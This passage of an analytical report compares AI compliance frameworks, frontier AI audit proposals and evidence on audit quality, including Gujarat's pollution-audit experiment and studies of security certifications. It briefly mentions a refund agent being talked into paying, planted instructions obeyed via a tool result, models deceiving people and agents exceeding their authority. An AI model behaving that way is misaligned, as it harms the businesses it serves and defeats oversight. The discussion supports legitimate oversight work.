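All five frameworks are rated "none" for coverage of shadow AI and of alert fatigue, which occurs when security staff receive more warnings than they can read. The comparison does not include SOC 2.

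It also covers a different subject from the coverage table. Most of the ten causes describe the organisation, such as overstretched security teams or purchasing rules that ignore AI. The cause that comes closest to describing the AI system is "opaque AI decisions", for which ISO 42001 and the AI RMF are both rated "full". This is consistent with their "silent" ratings on honest reporting, because an agent's explanation of a refund can be clear but false.

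The paper has three authors, but that doesn't make the ratings as reliable as those of three independent raters. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the ratings as analytical judgements, made without a formal coding process, and they report no test of whether two people would rate the same clause alike. Some of the details are wrong or hard to reconcile:

- They credit the AI RMF with an "Explain function", though it has only the four functions that they list themselves.
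- They support another of the AI RMF's ratings with the code GV.OC-04, which belongs to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.
- Their text describes speed asymmetry and unclear responsibility for AI as unaddressed by all five frameworks. Their table gives the AI RMF "partial" for the former and all five frameworks "partial" for the latter.
- They place a ministry whose staff use consumer AI tools outside ISO 42001's scope, but the standard is for organisations that use AI as well as for those that provide it.

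The "none" rating for shadow AI is also debatable. The AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), which would help an organisation notice unapproved tools. This coverage looks "partial" by the paper's definition.

The paper is therefore a useful list of questions for a government body, but anyone relying on a particular rating should check it against the framework. Salahuddin and colleagues plan to test their typology with interviews, case studies and structured rounds of expert opinion. An easier first step would be to have two people rate the 50 cells separately and publish how often they agree. The coverage table above needs the same check.

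Kyrychenko and colleagues read more widely, covering more than 40 laws, standards and guides, but did not rate them. They conclude that the rules set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry one out. This is consistent with the large number of "process" cells.

### Can a good process vouch for the agent?

Critics of these frameworks argue that a standard for running an organisation can't show that a product is safe. Naik and colleagues describe a "last mile" problem, in which policies never become verified controls on the running system, so compliance rests on documents rather than evidence. They have a commercial interest, but the coverage table partly supports their argument.

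*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lessons from other industries. Security testers attack a system to look for unexpected weaknesses, and static checklists are less effective at finding these. Financial auditors have struggled with a focus on procedure, which can make them miss larger problems. They also face a persistent "expectations gap" between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more modest job auditors do.

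Defenders of the frameworks correctly point out that assurance was never meant to certify outputs. AICPA presents its criteria as a way to evaluate and report on controls, and NIST presents its Core as an aid to dialogue, understanding and risk management. But this doesn't help a shop that wants to know how often its agent pays the wrong people, because the report doesn't contain that information.

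The other reply is that good processes find and fix bad behaviour. Suppose an update from the model provider makes 2% of the agent's refunds wrong, and the firm's staff review 50 randomly chosen refunds a week. The first review has about a 64% chance of including a wrong refund, and four weeks of reviews have about a 98% chance. A firm that follows its process should catch the problem within a month, possibly long before the next outside test.

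The process is much worse at catching rare faults. If the update makes only 0.1% of refunds wrong, the firm needs about 14 weeks of reviews to have an even chance of seeing a wrong one. These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises a wrong refund. Someone who checks payments one at a time could look at all three parts of the $600 refund and find nothing wrong.

The critics' alternative, testing the product, has its own blind spots. Brundage and colleagues call them "abstraction errors", meaning that an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four, and all of them could happen at the refund firm even if the agent had just resisted 900 attacks:

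| Abstraction error | What it could look like at the refund firm |
|---|---|
| The testers examine the best-behaved system. | They attack the standard agent, but one large retailer uses a version with a $1,000 cap. |
| The configuration changes after the test. | An engineer relaxes a filter because it was blocking genuine complaints. |
| Safe parts make an unsafe whole. | The model ignores planted instructions in a chat, but obeys them when they come back from the order-lookup tool. |
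| The product is secure and something behind it isn't. | The agent resists every attack, but a former employee can still edit its prompt. |

A SOC 2 auditor would have a good chance of finding the former employee's access, which no number of attacks on the agent would reveal. The auditor might also find the relaxed filter by checking the records of recent changes. The other two errors require better tests, run on every version of the agent with all its tools connected.

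The critics have the better case for the shop's immediate decision. Recent test results for the version now in use would be more useful than a certificate, because they bear directly on whether customers can talk the agent into paying. The firm's processes mostly affect how long those results remain reliable. The joint AICPA and AIUC offering that Bramwell reports may combine both kinds of evidence.

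The defenders' second reply is also a factual claim that a company could support with evidence. The refund firm could publish how many faults its reviews found last year, how long each had gone unnoticed, and how many were discovered only because a shop complained. If most were discovered through complaints, the process isn't doing what its defenders expect.

### Where developers report the missing properties

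Dangerous capabilities and honest reporting depend heavily on the underlying model, so most published evidence about them comes from model developers. It appears mainly in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results.

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of leading models focus mostly on what the models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, such as deceive people. The compliance frameworks leave out most of these properties. But the refund firm can't simply adopt the results, because a model that rarely lies in the developer's tests might lie more often when prompted to keep every customer happy.

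The cards are also hard to check. Brundage and colleagues, who describe practice as of December 2025, report that many cards leave out details of the methods and some don't name the outside evaluators. Most evaluators could only send the model queries, as an ordinary customer can. They depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Each assessment described the model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again.

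Many leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Such a framework can contain a real threshold, but the company writes it and can revise it.

Laws have begun to require some of this material. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new such model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the 2025 law doesn't require an outside audit.

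The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, although companies choose whether to sign it. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, its chapter on safety and security commits a developer to the following steps:

1. It identifies the severe, large-scale risks that its model could create.
2. It evaluates the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be.
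3. It compares the results with risk tiers and acceptance criteria that it has set in advance.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it withholds, restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards, and assesses the risks again.

The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office and gives the office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It also gives several independent evaluators free access to the model, including the reasoning text the model produces before answering. In the coverage table's terms, the developer sets this threshold, but a regulator can read it and the developer has agreed in advance what happens if the model exceeds it.

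The code is more directly useful to the refund firm because a company that builds on a signatory's model can ask the signatory for documentation, and the signatory should supply up-to-date information within 14 days.

Brundage and colleagues compare these sources by the risks they cover. They rate information security as fully included in company policies, the EU code, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. They rate unintended behaviour, which would include an agent exceeding its authority, as fully included only in the EU code and partially included in the company policies and the two state laws. The state laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

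| Source | What it can add to the compliance reports | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results on dangerous capabilities and deception | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators whom it selects |
| Published safety framework | Capability limits, and the safeguards that go with them | Mainly the developer |
| SB 53 disclosures | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | California's attorney general can enforce the law |
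| EU code of practice | Evaluations, risk tiers and a commitment to act on them | The AI Office and independent evaluators |

### Proposals to audit frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* is also the most detailed proposal for closing these gaps. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Under the proposal, independent experts with access to confidential information would verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions.

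| Level | Length and access | What it should detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, plus internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness, and favourable results that the company picked out | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
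| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

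An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and might never find out that an engineer saved only the passing run of a test. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its records of release decisions, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels infeasible but thought heavy investment might make them possible during 2027.

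Auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high assurance level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The levels also set no maximum failure rate. Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice, so a weak policy could still make the audit easy where the law and industry practice add little.

The proposal is strongest on outdated results. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it is valid, and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. A test result for the refund agent, for example, might be valid only for version 8 of the model, prompt 214 and the current set of tools. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review big changes when they happen, and use software to monitor everything else.

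Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them. The body's standards would need government approval, and it would be modelled on the regulator that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and AI companies. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, and two work for AIUC, so some of them could gain business if the proposal is adopted.

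The refund firm is unlikely to buy one of these audits, because even the cheapest would cost $300,000, as much as 1,500 forbidden refunds of $200 each. The price makes more sense for a model provider, because thousands of deployers could rely on the same audit, but that audit would not cover the refund firm's own prompt, tools and refund cap.

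## How well the audits are done: inspections and a field experiment

A SOC 2 report might state that the auditor inspected 25 of the refund firm's changes and found an approval for each. A shop reading the report has to trust that the auditor opened those 25 records. If the auditor copied the sentence from another client's report, the choice of criteria hardly matters.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

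The refund firm picks its SOC 2 auditor, negotiates the fee and decides which systems the examination will cover, while the shops that rely on the report have no say. Zeltser, the security writer who also examined AIUC-1, attributes many of the complaints he hears from other security chiefs to this arrangement. He thinks that companies have an incentive to favour controls that produce good-looking evidence, and that auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business.

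Suppose one auditor offers the refund firm a ten-week examination for $40,000, and another a two-week examination for $8,000. If the shops only check that a report exists, the second offer is better for the firm because it costs less and is less likely to turn up exceptions that the sales team would have to explain.

Other incentives favour careful audits. An accountant can lose their licence, and a large customer may reject a report that looks generic. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, argues in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that companies that care about their customers' data appreciate a proper examination because the findings help them improve. This is probably true of many companies, but a shop can't tell from a clean opinion whether the refund firm is one of them.

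### Compliance platforms

That article, from February 2026, is mainly about compliance platforms, which connect to a company's systems and collect evidence in one place. The company no longer has to send its auditor dozens of screenshots. The accountants in the article welcome this, but they worry about how some vendors sell the service.

Dozens of vendors now compete, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Most of them aren't accounting firms, so they can't issue a SOC 2 opinion themselves. Some send clients to networks of accounting firms that they have built. These firms are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. The marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

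An accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one platform has to please the platform as well as its clients. If the platform has promised a report in three weeks, and the accountant takes three months and finds ten exceptions, the platform can send its next client elsewhere. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki warns that contracts with platforms can threaten accountants' independence if they limit accountants' freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

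The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and easier to obtain, which is a fair point, especially for small companies. Some of the vendors' critics also compete with the firms they criticise. Terry O'Brien, who works for Schellman, says any five reports from some firms are the same apart from the client's logo, but he doesn't say how many firms work this way. Pawlicki says most SOC reports are sound, but gives no figure either.

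### The allegations against Delve

The most prominent accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered compliance services. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous Substack post in March 2026 accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited overseas firms. According to The American Bazaar, the writer claimed to work at a former client of Delve and to have investigated Delve with others. The post alleged that Delve had falsely convinced "hundreds of customers they were compliant" with security and privacy rules.

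Delve disputes this. It called the post "misleading", said it contained inaccurate claims, and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors. Their departure doesn't show that the accusations are true, since a company might leave just to protect its reputation.

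Similar reports alone can't settle the dispute, because SOC 2 opinions use largely standard wording and two small companies that rent the same cloud services may have nearly the same controls. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test results at two very different companies would be much harder to explain. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should show who tested what and when, but customers don't normally see them.

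In the April podcast, Pawlicki described vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which accountants then sign without doing any of the work. She didn't name a company.

### How accountants inspect one another

Accounting firms that do this work have to undergo peer review, normally every three years. An accountant from another firm selects some engagements, reads the working papers and decides whether each engagement followed professional standards. An engagement that didn't follow them in all material respects is called "nonconforming". If the problems are serious, the reviewed firm may have to change how it manages quality or pay an outsider to review its completed work.

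In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to the risks of quick SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is concerned about firms whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from one client to the next. These engagements are nonconforming, even if the client's controls are good, because the auditor hasn't responded to that client's particular risks.

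Reviewing a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough, because a reviewer can't recognise a template without a second report to compare it with. The alert therefore tells reviewers to ask which platforms the firm uses, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers suggest a higher risk, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

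Five reports should be enough to catch a firm that works mostly from a template. If half of its reports are copies and the reviewer picks five at random, there is about an 81% chance that at least two of them are copies, so the reviewer can see the match. If only a tenth are copies, the chance falls to about 8%. Reviewers could avoid this problem by running all of a firm's reports through text-comparison software.

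The test results could also show that an audit firm is filling in a template. Suppose that 1% of changes at the firm's clients lack approval. A sample of 25 changes would contain no unapproved ones about 78% of the time, so one clean report is unremarkable. But 100 clean reports would be practically impossible at that rate, and would suggest a template unless the clients' software blocks unapproved changes.

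The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of review teams on 1 June 2026, before they reviewed firms with SOC 2 practices. Reviews follow a three-year cycle, so a firm reviewed just before June might not face the new approach until 2029. The AICPA also has a programme in which experts re-examine some reviewers' work. It considers the programme effective, but the article gives no figures on how many SOC 2 engagements reviewers have found nonconforming.

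Another weakness of peer review is that the firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer. Peer review also doesn't cover people who never enrol. According to Pawlicki, accountants outside the programme who sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law, as are unlicensed people who pose as accountants. But somebody has to notice and complain to the state's accountancy board. A shop can at least check that the refund firm's auditor has a licence and ask for the auditor's latest peer review result.

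The AICPA is considering further measures, including a SOC Quality Center that could act as a badge of quality for member firms. Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that the AICPA is also weighing how technology and private equity investment affect auditors' independence.

### Oversight of ISO certifiers

National accreditation bodies check ISO certifiers every year, and part of the check is watching a real audit. This is a good way to find out whether the auditors are competent, but a weaker check on whether they are careful the rest of the time, since most people work more carefully when an inspector is in the room.

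The incentives are also similar to those in SOC 2. The company chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body. The independence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 don't change who pays.

There is little public evidence on how well this oversight works. A buyer can usually look up whether a certifier's accreditation is current, but this doesn't show how many of its certificates a second audit would confirm. To find that out, someone would have to send new auditors to a random sample of certified companies and compare the two sets of findings. Researchers in India did something very similar with pollution audits.

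### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and files a report with the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

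But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

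The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the pollution board made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
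3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system, which those plants' auditors hadn't expected. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under both systems with the colleges' measurements from nearly the same time.

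| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliance rate over the rechecked rate, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecked readings were above it. The large cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that auditors were inventing plausible numbers. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

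Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit if the plant was under the new system. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, which is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers have some weaker evidence on this. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check there too.

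### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* and says it covered air and water. In the paper, however, the reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

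The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that these readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants also gave very high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, probably because the pollution board rarely punished smaller violations severely, so more accurate audits gave other plants little reason to change. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% above the limit.

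The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300. The system would have been worth paying for even if the benefit had been only a third as large. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed approval from the state's High Court, which had created the audit system. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random through its software and setting their fees.

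The board didn't adopt the on-site rechecks. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the delay. Two other states considered similar audit schemes, but neither had changed its system by 2019.

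Leaving out the rechecks could undermine the other reforms. Duflo and colleagues argue that without them, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work, or share the money with the plant in return for a favourable report. The 80% reduction in false reports is evidence for the full package, so it doesn't establish that the version Gujarat adopted works as well.

### What carries over to AI audits

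Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in all such markets face a conflict of interest or at least weak incentives to tell the truth. Their examples include ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart to ISO 27001. They also caution that their results may not apply elsewhere. Gujarat's audits often sold for less than the cost of doing them properly, and everyone involved already thought the system was failing, so the 29% figure should not be used as an estimate of how many SOC 2 test results are false.

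The reforms themselves would be fairly easy to translate:

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for the refund firm's SOC 2 report |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body picks the auditor from a list of qualified firms. |
| A flat fee from a central fund | Audited companies pay into a fund, which pays enough for real testing. |
| Unannounced rechecks | A second accountant repeats a fifth of the tests soon afterwards. |
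| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if their results match the second accountant's. |

Random assignment would probably meet the most resistance. A new auditor needs time to understand a company's systems, and the company may not want a stranger to see its code. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments for complex audits could last longer than a year. Rechecks would be easier to introduce, because the company could keep its chosen auditor.

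Approval records are in some ways easier to recheck than pollution. Smoke from a chimney varies from day to day, but an approval in a permanent log stays the same. If the first auditor reported 25 approvals and the second finds only 19 in the same records, the discrepancy needs an explanation. A judgement about whether a control is well designed is harder to recheck, because two honest accountants could disagree.

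The agent's behaviour is even harder to recheck. The refund firm makes about 11 changes in ten days, so a second tester arriving after the same delay as in Gujarat could be testing a different agent. The firm would have to save a copy of the version the first tester used. Even then, the two testers' results could differ by chance. If 2% of attacks succeed, two honest testers who each try 900 could easily count 14 successes and 22.

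The biggest difference is that pollution has an agreed measurement. In Gujarat, the auditors and the people who rechecked their work used the same technology and procedures, and compared the results with a legal limit. There is no standard set of attacks for testing refund agents, so a tester who wanted to please the client could write easy attacks instead of inventing numbers. A second tester who repeated those attacks would confirm the result.

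Rechecks of the agent would therefore work best if the second tester repeated the original attacks on the saved version, to check whether the first tester reported the results honestly, and also tried new attacks of their own, to check whether the original ones were too easy.

More accurate reports help only if someone acts on them. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas the refund firm answers mostly to its customers. If the shops would buy the agent anyway, the firm might not fix anything even after an accurate report of a 5% attack success rate.

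A group of shops could try rechecks without waiting for the AICPA or a regulator. Their contracts could allow a second accountant to repeat the change-approval test from a supplier's latest SOC 2 report, and each year the group could order this recheck for a few suppliers chosen at random. Each recheck would cover only 25 records, so it should cost far less than a new examination. Auditors wouldn't know in advance which of their reports would be rechecked.

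## Whether certified organisations have better outcomes: statistical studies

If the shops' rechecks confirmed every test result in the refund firm's SOC 2 report, the shops would know that the auditor had done the work. They would still not know whether companies with such reports suffer fewer breaches than companies without them. Simply counting breaches in both groups can badly overstate or understate the difference.

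### Why certified companies can look worse than they are

Companies choose whether to seek certification, so certified and uncertified companies differ even before any audit. Statisticians call these differences selection effects. Careful companies may apply because they expect to pass easily, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Companies with a lot of sensitive data may apply because their customers insist, but attackers also prefer these companies, which would make certification look useless or even harmful.

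There is some direct evidence of selection. Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind (2020), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, found that larger and more innovative German firms were more likely to hold ISO 27001 certificates. Larger firms also report more harm. In a survey of about 1,100 German companies described by SC Media, one in seven information-sector companies reported damage from cyber incidents in 2025, compared with one in five of those with at least 100 employees. Similarly, Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, found that companies that manage data for corporate customers are more likely to have a SOC report.

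An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that certification cuts every company's yearly risk of a breach by a fifth, and that 80% of certified companies are large, compared with 20% of uncertified ones.

| | Large companies | Small companies | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 8% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Uncertified | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |

In this example, certification helps both large and small companies, yet the certified group has nearly twice the breach rate of the uncertified group. Researchers can correct for size by comparing companies of similar size, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as how careful the managers are.

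Timing is another problem, because companies often improve their security after a breach. Breach counts are also unreliable, because many breaches never become public and a company with good monitoring discovers intrusions that a careless one would miss. If certification improves monitoring, it could increase the number of known breaches while reducing the true number.

Finally, serious breaches are rare, so a study needs many companies. If 5% of uncertified companies have a breach each year and certification lowers this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

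### Security controls at 993 Israeli companies

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses unusually good data from a compulsory government survey, which 2,020 of the 2,500 selected Israeli companies answered. The survey covered security controls rather than certificates, but SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are supposed to work largely by getting companies to use such controls.

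The researchers analysed the 993 companies that knew about a 2017 government directive on cyber defence. Each company reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had needed to handle an attack in the previous 12 months. The average company used 15 measures, and 46% had handled an attack. The 46% includes failed attempts, so it is much higher than a breach rate would be.

In the simple comparison, each additional security measure, such as encryption or strong passwords, was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after the researchers allowed for company size, revenue and industry. This is probably because companies add measures after an attack or when they expect one, rather than because the measures attract attackers.

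To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect incidents only by changing how many measures a company uses. They chose full implementation of the 2017 directive. The 384 companies that reported full implementation used about 1.2 more measures than similar companies, and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49% of the rest.

With this method, the estimated effect reverses sign, and each additional measure lowers the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 1 point (*p* = 0.09). The researchers also estimate that adopting all six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and regular updates, cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the companies most at risk. That estimate is even less certain, with an interval from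 a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5.

Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a company is vigilant. But vigilant companies probably also train their staff better and configure their systems more carefully, so the estimated effect of the 20 measures would include the benefits of this. The researchers argue that the method probably underestimates the effect instead, because some companies may have implemented the directive after an attack. Both errors could be present. The study is decent evidence that controls help, but it gives little indication of how much.

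The same timing problem appears in research on American hospitals. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach, and another in which hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

### ISO 27001, audits and security

Few studies directly examine how ISO 27001 or SOC 2 relates to security outcomes. One exception is Øyvind Toftegaard's analysis of Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to NTNU's page about his work, *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, the estimated effect of ISO 27001 certification on technical security was positive for small operators, inconclusive for medium-sized ones and negative for large ones.

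Small operators might gain more because they had no organised approach to security before, while large ones might mostly gain paperwork. The large operators that sought certificates may also have had weaker security to begin with. The study measured technical security rather than breaches. Toftegaard's doctoral thesis concludes that regulators should combine managerial and technical requirements, which fits the mixed result.

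The best evidence that auditing itself reduces breaches comes from financial audits, which include tests of the IT controls that affect a company's accounts. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied auditors whose testing of IT controls had been faulted by the US audit regulator. When these auditors improved their testing, their clients became significantly less likely to have a data breach. The comparison is stronger because the regulator, not the clients, prompted the improvement. The finding suggests that audit quality affects security, but it may not apply to SOC 2, because SOC 2 examinations cover different controls and many SOC 2 auditors are small firms that don't audit public companies.

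Weaker evidence often appears in marketing. PECB, which sells certification, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. The claim in the title may well be true, but if 5% of large companies were certified and certification had no effect on breaches, a list of ten breached companies would still contain no certified ones about 60% of the time.

### Sales and share prices

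More research measures how certification affects a company's business. *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) measured abnormal returns, the part of a company's share price change that wider market movements don't explain. These returns were negative after 76 ISO 27001 certifications but positive after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme. Other researchers have found positive returns or no reaction after ISO 27001 announcements.

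Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about security, because share prices reflect expected profits. Companies need Cyber Essentials to bid for some British government contracts, so investors may have expected more sales rather than better security.

Schoenfeld's figures also concern commercial value. He found that 29% of S&P 500 companies have SOC audits, and that these audits are associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. He reasons that managers would pay this only if the benefits were at least as large. That seems fair, but the benefits could come entirely from keeping contracts the company would otherwise lose. His data combine SOC 2 with other SOC reports.

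The certificate's commercial value is part of the selection problem. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied the spread of ISO 27001 in 128 countries and concluded that organisations may use the certificate as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. A company hiding weak security can want to send that signal as much as a careful company does.

### Edelman's study of trust seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows what can happen when a certificate is easy to get. It studies seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the websites' self-assessments.

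To measure trustworthiness independently of the seal, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers, scanned for spyware, and checked for scams and excessive pop-ups. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

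| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It was smaller but still present when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways than simple pages.

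Edelman explains this as adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites are. In his data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward led it to require a change from a member. The study doesn't suggest that getting a seal made any site worse.

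TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may have been real improvements, but a dubious site that improves its privacy policy can still send its visitors hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe's rules allowed this, so Edelman was partly measuring practices the seal did not cover. He argues that visitors saw the seal as a general sign of good practice, much as some buyers see a SOC 2 report as a sign that an AI product is safe.

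Sites with BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better, with 3 of 287 (1.0%) untrustworthy. At the general rate, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that stricter checks work. Edelman's text contradicts his table on complex sites, so one of them must be wrong. He writes that the result also holds for these sites, but the figure in his table is negative, which would mean that certified sites were less trustworthy.

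The 5.4% figure shouldn't be applied to SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which require outside auditors to examine evidence. The mechanism could still apply to the quickest and cheapest SOC 2 reports. If a careless company can get a clean report in two weeks, it has at least as much reason to buy one as a careful company does.

### New York City's bias audits

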